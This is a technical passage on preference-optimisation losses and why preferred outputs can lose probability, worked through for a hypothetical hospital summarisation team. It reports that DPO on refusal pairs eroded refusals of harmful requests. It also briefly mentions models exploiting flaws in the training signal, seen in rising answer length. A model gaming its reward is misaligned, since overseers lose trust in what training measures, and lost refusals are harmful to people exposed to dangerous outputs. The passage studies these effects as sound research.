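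Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, paired two one-word answers, and ran DPO on a single prompt. They repeated each combination ten times with different prompts and averaged the largest fall during training. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when "Yes" was preferred to "No". The tokens that gained were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 when "No" was preferred to "Never", and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They call a displacement catastrophic if the probability goes to outputs much worse than the preferred one, often with the opposite meaning. Results were similar for models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning and for models trained with IPO.

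The result seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who prove that DPO raises the probability of the preferred output when both outputs are single tokens. Their proof assumes that only the model's last layer changes and that the model initially divides its probability evenly among a number of tokens. Razin and colleagues allowed the whole model to change. In their theory, the preferred output's probability falls because of the vectors the model uses to represent its vocabulary. A DPO step moves the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". What the two words share, such as negation, largely cancels out, so the difference may point towards an unrelated word or an opposite one.

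For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derive a score that a developer can compute before training. A model produces a hidden embedding, a vector that summarises the text so far, at every token. If H_pref and H_dis are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and the dispreferred output, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = (inner product of H_pref and H_dis) − (squared norm of H_pref)

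This score has the same form as S − N_pref, with embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred output's likelihood. The derivation assumes that training can move each embedding freely. It also assigns the value 1 to a set of coefficients that the researchers found to be mostly positive.

They tested the score on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They ranked its pairs by CHES, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, and trained a model with DPO on each subset. Ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the probability of preferred outputs fell. That probability fell a great deal in the highest-scoring subset and rose in the lowest. Results were similar for three models, for a second dataset and for IPO. Subsets ranked by edit distance showed no such pattern,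 and preferred outputs became more likely in almost all of them.

That is good evidence that CHES beats edit distance on ordinary preference data, but weaker evidence about minimal edits. UltraFeedback pairs are separately written answers, so even those with the smallest edit distances probably differ far more than a clinician's summary and the same summary with a few words added. In the GPT-2 test, where the outputs differed by one word, a longer shared ending made the fall worse.

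Razin and colleagues showed the practical danger when they used DPO to train models to refuse harmful requests. Each model generated two answers to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a second model chose the preferred one. Although no pair favoured compliance over refusal, training reduced the refusal rate on these same requests from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent in Gemma-2B-IT.

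Type B pairs resemble those pairs of refusals, since both summaries are good and the label marks a small difference between them. It would do the team little harm if probability moved from one careful summary to another, but in the refusal experiment it moved to a kind of answer labeled as worse.

### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced the lost probability to how a model converts logits into probabilities. A step that lowers one token's log-probability lowers its logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so tokens that are already likely gain most. The next table shows this for four tokens and a large step.

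| | Before | After pushing down token 4 | After pushing down token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Token 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Token 3 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Token 4 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Token 4 had only one percentage point of probability to lose, but pushing it down also lowered tokens 2 and 3 by more than nine points combined, and token 1 gained everything the other three lost. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the penalised text is already improbable and the model already gives something else a high probability. Pushing down the most likely token instead spreads its probability over the others.

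DPO has no safeguard against this at the start of a run, because its force is the same for every pair, even one whose dispreferred output the model would never write. The force shrinks as the gap grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of image-and-text models, argues that it often shrinks too little. It finds squeezing precisely where the dispreferred output is an "easy negative", for which the loss is already small but the gradient is still large. In reinforcement learning, *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences.

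Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of many kinds of output, including paraphrases of both members of each pair. Under DPO, every kind became less likely except the text made of the model's own most likely token at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63 nats within eight epochs, or passes through the data.

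Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the same quantities for several losses. They used Pythia-410M and 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Under DPO, the log-probability of the preferred outputs fell by 11.9 nats, that of the dispreferred outputs by 26.4, and that of unrelated outputs by 27.6, while that of the model's most likely text rose by 5.9. Under IPO, the preferred outputs fell by only 1.0 nats. In this setting, IPO's finite target removed most of the fall without decoupling, though the preferred outputs still became less likely.

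The newer results also show that the change in likelihood depends on the model and the data, so a team can't infer from published falls that its own model will show one. On the same conversations, Mouiche and Bahi found that DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred outputs by 6.2 nats in Qwen1.5-7B but by 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of about the same size. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of LLaMA-7B's preferred outputs rose by 1.1 nats.

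*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the preferred output's likelihood may not fall until late in training. In a DPO run with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, this likelihood rose slightly and then declined. Similarly, N_pref − S started positive and turned negative during training.

Squeezing affects the hospital team's two types of pair very differently. In type A, the dispreferred output is the model's own draft, which is likely under the model, so pushing it down should free probability for other summaries. In type B, the dispreferred output is a clinician's summary, which is much less likely under the model. To the extent that the push in favour of the edited version does not cancel the push against the clinician's summary, probability should move to the model's usual drafts, which leave out medication changes.

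Ren and Sutherland conclude that sampling outputs from the model helps, because these outputs are rarely improbable. But the refusal experiment used only the model's own outputs, and the displacement was still catastrophic. Sampling from the model reduces squeezing, but it doesn't make two similar outputs less similar.

### When a fall is harmless or unavoidable

A fall in the preferred output's probability isn't always a fault. Any change to a model's distribution makes some texts less likely, and texts sampled from the reference model lose log-probability on average. Their average log-ratio, log(p/p_ref), is exactly −KL(p_ref, p), where p is the trained model and p_ref is the reference model. This average is never positive because KL divergence is never negative.

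This identity doesn't imply that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the preferred output, although *MaPPO* (2025) says that Rafailov and colleagues drew that conclusion from it. The identity applies to the average log-ratio over all the reference model's outputs, not to each output separately. Suppose that the reference model produces two outputs with a probability of 0.5 each, and that training raises the preferred output's probability to 0.8 and lowers the other's to 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, and their average is −0.22, as the identity requires.

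How far the argument applies to a trusted output depends on where that output came from. If the hospital's reference model was not trained on clinicians' summaries, they are not typical of what it generates, and the identity doesn't limit how much their probability can rise. If the team first fine-tunes the reference model on clinicians' summaries, new summaries by the same clinicians will resemble the model's own samples, and almost any further training will make them somewhat less likely on average. Requiring that no trusted output ever lose probability would then rule out almost all further training.

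Experience also suggests that a drop in the preferred output's likelihood often does no damage. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) found that methods which lower the likelihood of dispreferred outputs performed much better than methods which don't, although DPO often lowered the likelihood of the preferred output too. Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following, and infer that displacement is often benign there.

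Whether a drop in the preferred output's probability is harmful depends on which outputs become more likely instead. If the log-probability of the clinician's summary falls by 5 nats, training has done what the team wanted if the model now writes other accurate summaries that state their uncertainty, but it has failed if the probability has moved to drafts with wrong dates. The log-ratio of the clinician's summary is the same in both cases, so the team can only be sure which has happened by reading fresh outputs. It can also track the log-probabilities of some of the model's original drafts. It is a bad sign if these drafts become more likely while the clinicians' summaries become less likely.

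Training can also do harm when the preferred output becomes more likely. Jian and colleagues sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small model and trained it with DPO to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. They left the model's most likely answer out of both sets. Training raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, as intended, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. If the omitted answer is wrong, training reinforces an error that appears in none of the preference pairs.

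### Checking the pairs before training

The team can estimate how each output's probability will first move without a full training run. A single pair requires the gradients of the two log-probabilities at the reference model, taken over the parameters that training will change. The preferred output's probability should fall if S exceeds N_pref. Cosine similarity alone is not enough to predict this, because the threshold depends on the gradients' norms. In the linear model above, the preferred output's probability falls because the cosine is 0.75 and the ratio of the preferred gradient's norm to the rejected gradient's is only 0.5. If the norms were swapped, the same cosine would make both outputs' probabilities rise.

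Other pairs move the same parameters, so a forecast for the whole dataset is better. DPO, IPO and SPPO all give every pair equal weight at the first step. The team can therefore add up the log-probability gradients of all the preferred outputs, subtract those of all the dispreferred ones, and take the inner product of this total with the log-probability gradient of any text. A negative result predicts that the text's log-probability will initially fall. Equivalently, the team can take one very small step of plain gradient descent on the full dataset, measure every log-probability again and discard the step.

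The forecast should cover the clinicians' summaries in both types of pair, whatever their labels, and some of the model's own drafts. If the summaries are forecast to become less likely and the drafts more likely, the team has found the harmful pattern before training.

Passing this test does not guarantee that the preferred output will stay as likely. In the GPT-2 experiment, it became less likely even where the measured gradients did not meet the condition for a fall. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the calculation being only approximate, since it assumes infinitely small steps. The run by Jian and colleagues shows that the sign can also change later. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradient separately for each parameter, which alters the inner products. Running a few trial steps with the real optimiser and learning rate is a useful additional check.

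CHES takes less compute, since it requires only one forward pass over the data and no gradients. It has no absolute threshold, so it is useful for ranking pairs within a dataset. The hospital team should use the length-normalised version, which divides each sum of embeddings by the number of tokens in its output. Razin and colleagues found that the inner products between embeddings are nearly always positive, so the raw score tends to be low when the preferred output is the longer one. Edits that state uncertainty add words, so the raw score could make type B pairs look safe just because the preferred output is longer. The normalised score for two nearly identical texts would be close to zero, which is high compared with the scores of pairs that differ more.

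To check for squeezing, the team can compare the dispreferred output's average log-probability per token with that of the model's own drafts. If the dispreferred output's value is much lower, training on that pair would reduce the probability of text that is already improbable under the model.

What to do with a flagged pair depends on why it was created. Razin and colleagues discarded most of theirs. Training on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores prevented the loss of refusals, and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Keeping 5 per cent of a 200-pair dataset would leave only ten pairs. The researchers caution that they have not shown such filtering to be useful beyond this kind of task.

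Flagged type A pairs are easy to repair. The team can generate several drafts from the model for each record and choose a dispreferred draft that differs clearly from the clinician's summary, ideally one with an identifiable error. This keeps the label sound and reduces the shared gradient.

The summaries in a type B pair are deliberately similar, so that they differ only in the feature the conjecture is about. A filter would probably remove most of these pairs, which are needed to test the conjecture. Rewriting the edited summaries to make them more distinct would introduce other differences, and the team could no longer tell which difference the model had learned. It is better to keep the flagged type B pairs separate, train with a loss that keeps the clinician's summary from becoming less likely, and compare the result with a run that leaves those pairs out.

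## Setting SPPO's targets to protect a trusted output

SPPO gives each output its own target, but the usual targets of 1/2 and −1/2 come directly from the pair's label. If the label marks a clinician's summary as dispreferred, SPPO trains the model to make that summary less likely. To protect the summary, the hospital team has to give it a different target and choose a beta at which that target has a noticeable effect.

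### A target for each role

Wu and colleagues write the loss in two ways. The version for a single pair uses the probability p that the preferred output a beats the dispreferred output b, and sets their targets to p − 1/2 and 1/2 − p. These targets sum to zero, so one can be positive only if the other is negative. The version in their algorithm sets each output's target separately to w − 1/2, where w is the output's win rate. This version lets the team choose the two targets independently, and it works even for an output that has no partner.

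In type A pairs, the clinician's summary is the preferred output. Setting w to 1 gives it a target of 1/2, so the loss pushes its probability up from the first step. The team can keep this target.

A trusted output may also tie with its partner, for instance if two clinicians have summarised the same record equally well. Then w is 1/2 and the target is zero. The log-ratio is already zero at the start of training, so this target produces no gradient at first. If training on other pairs later raises or lowers the log-ratio, the loss pushes it back towards zero.

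The team has good reason to reject the standard target of −1/2 for the clinician's summary in type B pairs, where it is the dispreferred output. Hard labels would train the model to make clinicians' summaries much more likely in type A pairs and much less likely in type B pairs, although the same clinicians wrote both sets.

### A type B pair under different targets

The next table shows what each choice asks of a type B pair when beta is 0.1.

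| | Target for the edited summary (nats) | Target for the clinician's summary (nats) | Clinician's summary at its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none | not fixed |
| SPPO, hard label | +5 | −5 | about 150 times less likely |
| SPPO, p = 0.7 | +2 | −2 | about 7 times less likely |
| SPPO, p = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | unchanged |
| SPPO, w = 1 and w = 1/2 | +5 | 0 | unchanged |
| SPPO, win rates against drafts | +3.6 | +2.5 | about 12 times more likely |

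DPO keeps pushing the clinician's summary down relative to the edited one. In SPPO, lowering p can express doubt about the conjecture, but it protects the clinician's summary only if p is exactly 1/2, and then SPPO doesn't push the edited summary up either. A single number can't represent both the team's doubt about the label and its trust in the clinician's summary, because these are separate judgements.

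Setting the win rates to 1 for the edited summary and 1/2 for the clinician's summary raises the edited summary's probability and leaves the clinician's where it is. If the conjecture is wrong, the model will have learned some unnecessary hedging, but no target will have pushed it away from the clinician's wording. The drawback is a smaller target gap, 1/2 instead of 1, so the loss separates the two versions less strongly.

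The last row uses win rates against the model's own outputs, as SPPO's derivation requires. In the toy version of the hospital example, the correct gaps imply that a clinician's summary beats a draft three times in four and an edited summary beats a draft six times in seven. If nearly all the model's outputs are drafts, these are the two win rates, and both targets are positive. But the targets differ by only 1.1 nats, so training on them teaches the conjecture weakly. In SPPO's theory, later rounds would make up for this, because the model's outputs would improve and become harder to beat. A team that trains for only one round has to decide how large a gap to set between the targets.

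The protection in the last two rows comes from the chosen targets, because the squared loss only pulls each output towards its target. With a target of −1/2, the loss would pull the clinician's summary back down even if other pairs had raised it.

### Holding the trusted output and the initial dip

Changing the target also changes how training begins. Hard-label SPPO can make both outputs less likely at first. With targets of 1/2 and 0, the first step acts only on the edited summary, so it is an ordinary step of supervised fine-tuning on that text.

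For these targets, the earlier linear model of two entangled outputs has the following solution:

a(t) = 0.5 − 0.073 × e^(−9.24t) − 0.427 × e^(−0.757t)

b(t) = 0.177 × e^(−0.757t) − 0.177 × e^(−9.24t)

The edited summary becomes more likely throughout training. The clinician's summary also becomes more likely at first, with b reaching 0.13, but b then returns to zero, so neither summary falls below its starting probability. If the gradients are parallel, the model can't separate the two texts at all, and training ends with a at 0.1 and b at 0.2. With hard labels, it would end with a at −0.1 and b at −0.2.

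This depends on the two gradients pointing in broadly the same direction. If their inner product were negative, raising the probability of the edited summary would lower that of the clinician's summary until the zero target pulled it back. This is unlikely when the two summaries share nearly all their wording, and the gradient check before training would reveal it.

Another drawback of a zero target is that once the clinician's summary rises above its starting probability, the loss pushes it back down, including the wording it shares with the edited version. A small positive target, such as 0.25, lets the clinician's summary rise along with the edited one and still leaves a gap of 0.25 between them.

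### Estimating a win rate

Wu and colleagues' preference model, PairRM, gives the probability that each of the five sampled outputs beats each of the others. An output's win rate is the average of these probabilities and a comparison with itself, which counts as a tie (0.5). An output that beats the other four with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 therefore has a win rate of (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.74 and a target of 0.24.

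Because of the tie, an estimate from five samples must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, which keeps the targets between −0.4 and 0.4. With two samples the limits are 0.25 and 0.75, so applying the same procedure to a single pair whose label is certain would give targets of 1/4 and −1/4. The hard-label targets of 1/2 and −1/2 are more extreme than any that Wu and colleagues' estimates could produce.

Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of using fewer comparisons. They still paired the best and worst of five outputs, but estimated the win rates from only those two. They evaluated the model on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds, the length-corrected score was 28.3 per cent, against 28.5 per cent with all five comparisons. Without the correction, the difference was larger, at 28.2 against 31.0 per cent. They conclude that SPPO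 is robust to noise in the win rates.

That result is little reassurance about type B pairs. In the experiment, both outputs came from the current model, so each was at least compared with the kind of text the model writes. In a type B pair, the opponent is an edited version of a clinician's summary, so the label implies a win rate of 0 for a text whose true win rate may be 0.75. This error is systematic, so adding more type B pairs wouldn't average it out.

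The team can correct it with a small number of extra comparisons. Suppose it generates one draft for each of 30 records and asks a clinician who doesn't know which text is which to choose between the draft and the original summary. If the summary wins 24 times, the estimated win rate is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.07. The team could then use a target of 0.3 for every clinician's summary, which is 3 ± 0.7 nats at a beta of 0.1. This rough estimate ignores differences between records, but the assumption it replaces is certainly wrong.

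### When the judge is too confident

If clinicians have no time to judge the outputs, a model can do it, but its win rates may be badly wrong for similar texts. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared win rates from PairRM, a judge model, with the similarity of the two outputs in each pair. Similarity was measured with an encoder, a model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. PairRM often gave win rates far from 1/2 even when the similarity exceeded 0.9. SPPO treats these win rates as exact targets, so it trains the model strongly on differences that may be only noise from the judge.

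Their correction moves the win rate towards a tie as the similarity s increases:

corrected win rate = 1/2 + (1 − s) × (estimated win rate − 1/2)

If the similarity is 0.95, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.52 and the target falls from 0.4 to 0.02. Chen and colleagues expect weaker targets to make it harder for the model to distinguish the two outputs, so they also add a term to the loss that pushes the model's internal representations of them apart.

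On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's third-round score was 44.8 per cent with SPPO alone, 46.2 with only the corrected win rates, 45.2 with only the added term, and 47.5 with both changes. The correction also seems to help over successive rounds. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the same model's score fell from 31.0 in the first round to 29.8 in the third with SPPO alone, but rose from 30.0 to 31.5 with the full method.

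In a type B pair, this correction protects the clinician's summary, but the model then learns almost nothing about stating uncertainty. At a similarity of 0.97, the correction shrinks hard-label targets of 1/2 and −1/2 to 0.015 and −0.015, or 0.15 nats in each direction. Chen and colleagues assume that a confident preference between near-identical texts is a mistake, but the hospital team made its texts near-identical on purpose.

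They acknowledge a related weakness. General-purpose encoders can miss a small edit that changes the meaning, such as a single negation, and the correction then weakens a valid signal. Changing "pneumonia" to "probable pneumonia" is an edit of this kind. The correction never reverses the direction of training, because the factor 1 − s can't be negative. It suits type A pairs better, where a draft that is almost the same as the clinician's summary shouldn't count as a total failure. In type B pairs, the team could apply it to the clinician's target alone and leave the edited summary at 1/2. That would break the symmetry that Chen and colleagues' convergence proof depends on, but the proof concerns repeated self-play, not a single run on fixed pairs.

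### Why a very small beta removes the protection

Even a well-chosen target has little effect if it is too far away. Multiplying out the hard-label loss gives

SPPO loss = 1/2 − (a − b) + a² + b²

Only the squares depend on anything other than the gap. While a and b are close to zero, the squares are negligible, so SPPO behaves like a gap-only loss. How long this lasts depends on beta.

Wu and colleagues set eta to 1,000 in their experiments, which makes beta 0.001. Chen and colleagues used the same value. A target of 1/2 then corresponds to a log-ratio of 500 nats. An output with a log-probability of −200 can gain at most 200 nats, so it could never reach this target, and the loss would keep raising its probability throughout training.

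The opposite case, where both outputs have become less likely, shows how much protection the target gives. Suppose the preferred output's log-probability has fallen by 20 nats and the dispreferred output's by 40. The table lists the pull on each output as its distance from its target, which is half the force.

| | eta = 1,000 | eta = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| a | −0.02 | −2 |
| b | −0.04 | −4 |
| Pull on the preferred output | 0.52 upwards | 2.5 upwards |
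| Pull on the dispreferred output | 0.46 downwards | 3.5 upwards |

Both pulls started at 0.5. With eta at 1,000, they have barely changed, although the preferred output is now about 500 million times less likely. With eta at 10, the loss pulls both outputs' probabilities back up.

The initial dip grows in the same way. In the linear model with hard labels, a falls to −0.019 before it recovers, for any beta. That is 0.19 nats if eta is 10 and 19 nats if eta is 1,000. Log-probabilities won't stay linear over a change of 19 nats, but the comparison shows how much later the correction comes when eta is larger.

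A large eta weakens a zero target most. If the clinician's summary loses 20 nats, its zero target pulls it back up with a strength of 2 when eta is 10, but only 0.02 when eta is 1,000. With eta at 1,000, setting w to 1/2 removes the downward push that a hard label would have applied, but it doesn't hold the summary in place against the other pairs.

This also limits what the published experiments can show about decoupling. With eta at 1,000, a log-ratio has to reach 50 nats before it changes the push by a tenth. At smaller log-ratios, SPPO differs from a gap-only loss only if the two win rates give unequal pushes. When Wu and colleagues estimated win rates from only the pair's two outputs, the targets summed to zero and the pushes were equal, yet the length-corrected score hardly changed. Unless the log-ratios in those runs grew very large, separate targets probably contributed little to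 that score.

### Choosing eta

The team can choose eta by deciding how far it wants an output to move. A target of 1/2 is eta/2 nats for the whole text. If the text has n tokens and the intended change is d nats per token, then eta/2 = n × d, so

eta = 2 × n × d

For a 150-token summary, this gives the following values.

| eta | beta | Target for the whole summary (nats) | Average change in a token's probability |
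|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | up by 0.3 per cent |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | up by 3 per cent |
| 30 | 0.033 | 15 | up by 11 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 500 | 28 times as high |

The last row is impossible for the clinician's summary, whose typical token already has a probability of 0.45. The summary's log-probability is −120 nats and can't rise above zero, so eta/2 can't usefully exceed 120. The model would be memorising the summary long before that point, so a sensible eta is far below 240.

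The team can find a realistic d by fine-tuning a copy of the model on some of the clinicians' summaries and measuring how much the log-probability per token rises on held-out ones. If the rise is 0.05 nats, the rule gives an eta of 15. A short trial run with SPPO then shows whether the log-ratios grow large enough for the targets to matter. If they stay below a tenth of eta/2, the loss is still pushing them almost as hard as it did at the start, and the team should lower eta or train for longer.

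A smaller eta also keeps a trusted output closer to its starting point. Suppose the other pairs exert a constant downward pull of 0.1 on the clinician's summary. If the summary's target is zero, it settles where its own loss term pulls it up equally hard, which is 1 nat below its starting point if eta is 10 and 100 nats below if eta is 1,000. But eta can't be too small, because the targets for the edited summaries shrink with it. If eta is 1, the model could meet every target and still write much as it did before.

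The same eta requires a larger change per token in a short text. A target of 5 nats raises the average token's probability by about 3 per cent in a 150-token summary, but by about 40 per cent in a 15-token one. If lengths vary this much, the team can apply the rule to each output separately, so that eta grows with the number of tokens. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) handles length in a similar way, following an earlier loss, SimPO. It divides each output's log-probability by its number of tokens before comparing the two outputs.

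Changing eta also changes the size of the gradients, and the effect depends on how the loss is written in the code. Wu and colleagues' algorithm measures the error in nats, which makes the loss eta² times larger than the version in a and b. Reducing eta from 1,000 to 10 makes the first gradient 100 times smaller in the nats version and 100 times larger in the a and b version. The Adam optimiser largely cancels a constant factor like this, but plain gradient descent doesn't, so the learning rate needs checking again after any change to eta.

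### The error in the assumed constant

The zero target for a tie comes from Wu and colleagues' assumption that the normalising constant Z satisfies log Z = eta/2. The true value is never lower. Z is the average of exp(eta × w) over the model's own outputs, where w is an output's win rate, and by Jensen's inequality this is at least exp(eta × the average win rate). When a model plays against itself, its average win rate is exactly 1/2, so Z is at least exp(eta/2). The two are equal only if every output has a win rate of 1/2, in which case there is nothing to learn.

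SPPO's targets are therefore too high overall, and a model can't meet all of them at once. Suppose that hard labels give half of the model's probability to outputs with a win rate of 1 and the other half to outputs with a win rate of 0, and that eta is 2. The targets are +1 and −1 nats, so the probabilities would have to sum to

0.5 × e + 0.5 × e^(−1) = cosh(1) = 1.54

The winning half alone would need a total probability of 1.36. Log Z should be 1.43 instead of 1, so every target is 0.43 nats too high.

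The error can be much larger for other values of eta. Wu and colleagues set log Z to eta/2 by assuming that every comparison is a coin flip. They also work out the opposite extreme, where all outputs are strictly ordered from worst to best and log Z approaches log((e^eta − 1)/eta). This is 0.54 when eta is 1, close to the assumed 0.5, but about 993 when eta is 1,000. The correct target for the best possible output would then be 7 nats, not 500.

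At an eta of 10, log Z in the ordered case is 7.7 instead of SPPO's usual constant of 5, so only outputs with a win rate above 0.77 should become more likely. A clinician's summary that beats three out of four drafts should lose 0.2 nats of log-probability, but with the usual constant it gains 2.5. For a team that wants to protect this summary, the error is on the safe side because it makes the summary more likely.

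The impossible total needn't stop the team from meeting its own targets either. 200 long summaries together hold a negligible share of the model's probability, so each can gain 5 nats without pushing the total above one. The limit does apply to whole classes of text, so the model can't make every way of summarising a record more likely.

Wu and colleagues suggest tuning the constant k in log Z = k × eta, which lets the team adjust the protection directly. An output's target is w − k. With hard labels and the usual k of 1/2, a type B pair has targets of 1/2 and −1/2. Lowering k to 1/4 changes them to 3/4 and −1/4, and lowering it to 0 changes them to 1 and 0. The target of 0 holds the clinician's summary in place, and the gap between the two targets is still 1. Setting k to 0 would also raise the target for the faulty drafts in type A pairs from −1/2 to 0, so the team should change k only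 for type B pairs.

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, give a reason why the constant may not matter in ordinary self-play. The constant adds to the gradient a fixed number times the average gradient of the log-probability over the model's own samples, and that average is zero because probabilities always sum to one. The argument requires fresh samples from the model, so it doesn't apply to 200 fixed texts, some of which clinicians wrote. For these texts, the constant affects how hard the loss pushes each one's probability up or down. Even Wu and colleagues' data fit the argument imperfectly, since they trained on only the best and worst of five samples.

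### Training for more than one round

SPPO normally runs for several rounds, and each round measures log-ratios against the model that the previous round produced. A trusted output can therefore lose probability in every round while still meeting its target. With a target of −1/2 and an eta of 10, it could lose 5 nats per round, or 15 nats over three rounds. The team should keep the original reference model and measure trusted outputs against it in every round.

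Tang and colleagues build a similar safeguard into the loss with RSPO, which adds to SPPO a penalty for moving away from the original reference model. When they trained Mistral-7B with SPPO for nine rounds, performance began to decline after the third, which they attribute to over-optimisation against an imperfect judge. With their best penalty, the third-round AlpacaEval score was 35.4 per cent, compared with 28.5 per cent for SPPO. After the first round, however, the penalised model scored 23.2 per cent and SPPO 24.8, so a team that trains for only one round shouldn't expect the same benefit.

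The penalty also doesn't protect a particular trusted output. The best version of the penalty combined two forms of KL divergence. The first averages log-ratios over the trained model's outputs, so a text the model has stopped producing barely affects it. The second measures how much probability the reference model's outputs have lost. In the hospital's case, those outputs are mostly the faulty drafts, unless the team first fine-tunes the reference model on clinicians' summaries.

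## Other losses that hold the preferred output in place

SPPO is one of several losses that can stop the preferred output from losing probability during training. Some of the others push the preferred output up harder than they push the dispreferred one down, which can prevent any fall. The rest start with equal pushes, as DPO and SPPO do, and pull the preferred output back up once it has fallen.

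The earlier linear model of two entangled outputs helps distinguish these losses. In that model, the preferred output rises from the first step only if the upward push is more than 1.5 times the downward push. The model's figures below assume a beta of 0.1, so a value of 1 for a or b corresponds to 10 nats.

### KTO, APO-zero, NCA and PMPO

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published KTO in 2024 for data in which people mark single outputs as desirable or undesirable. Applied to both members of a pair, it is

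KTO loss = σ(z − a) + σ(b − z)

The baseline z estimates how far the model has moved from the reference model. KTO computes it from the batch by pairing prompts with outputs from other prompts and averaging their log-ratios. If the average is negative, KTO sets z to zero. With batches of four, this estimate is very noisy. APO-zero, which Karel D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed in the same year, is the same loss with z fixed at zero.

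Both losses reward a high a and a low b separately, but they only weakly keep the preferred output's probability from falling. σ flattens at both ends, so the upward push on a is strongest near z and weakens as a falls. When a is −2, the push is 42 per cent of its starting strength, and at −4 it is 7 per cent. In the linear model, the preferred output loses about 2 nats before recovering, ten times as much as under SPPO.

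NCA, by Huayu Chen and colleagues (2024), pulls much harder. For a single pair it is

NCA loss = −log σ(a) − 1/2 × log σ(−a) − 1/2 × log σ(−b)

NCA gives the preferred output a fixed target, much as SPPO does, and its only setting is beta. The first two terms pull a towards log 2, or 0.69, which is a gain of 6.9 nats. The upward push grows as a falls further below that value, up to four times its starting strength. The dispreferred output has no finite target, but the push against it fades as its probability falls.

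Guo, Li and Chen tested KTO and NCA while evaluating their own method, PRO. They trained Pythia-6.9B on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness and tracked the length of its answers, since a sudden increase often means that a model is exploiting a flaw in the training signal. With DPO, answers became much longer and the win rate against the dataset's preferred outputs dropped sharply. KTO had a milder version of the same problem, with average answer length growing from 113.6 to 235.6 and the win rate falling by 6.64 per cent. KTO and NCA clearly beat DPO on win rate over a range of betas. These results concern the quality of newly generated outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about the probability of the preferred ones.

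PMPO, which Abbas Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives good and bad examples separate weights. In terms of a and b, and apart from scaling, it is

PMPO loss = −w × a + (1 − w) × b + c × KL(p_ref, p)

Here w is between 0 and 1, and c sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference model. In the linear model, any w above 0.6 makes the probability of the preferred output rise from the first step. KTO also allows separate weights, with the same effect. But PMPO's first two terms push with constant force however far the outputs have moved, so only the penalty restrains them. This penalty, like the one in RSPO, does little to protect a particular clinician's summary.

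Unlike DPO, KTO and PMPO don't need complete pairs. The hospital team can therefore mark the clinicians' summaries as good in both types of data, mark the drafts as bad, and give the edited summaries a larger weight than the originals. Training then never pushes down the probability of a clinician's summary. However, the model learns the team's conjecture only from the difference in weights, which is a weak signal.

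### Cal-DPO

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, in *Cal-DPO*, add two squared errors to DPO so that each output's log-ratio has its own target. In terms of a and b, their loss is

Cal-DPO loss = −log σ((a − b) / beta) + [(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²] / beta²

The squared part of the Cal-DPO loss is the hard-label SPPO loss. At a beta of 0.1, its gradient on each log-ratio is twenty times as large as the DPO part's at the start of training, and by the time the log-ratios are 10 nats apart, the DPO part contributes almost nothing. Cal-DPO experiments are therefore useful evidence about SPPO's hard-label form, although the two methods have different origins.

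Cal-DPO did keep the probability of the preferred outputs up. Xiao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-7b-sft, on UltraFeedback and plotted the log-ratios during training. The average log-ratio of the preferred outputs fell below zero under DPO but kept rising under Cal-DPO. The same happened on the TL;DR summarisation data.

Cal-DPO also improved the benchmark scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 28.1 per cent before preference training, 21.8 after DPO and 34.9 after Cal-DPO. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, the three scores were 3.2, 10.5 and 21.7. SLiC, a gap-only loss that stops widening the gap once it is wide enough, reached 33.7 on GSM8K, so most of the improvement over DPO on that test was possible without decoupling. On IFEval, SLiC scored only 12.5.

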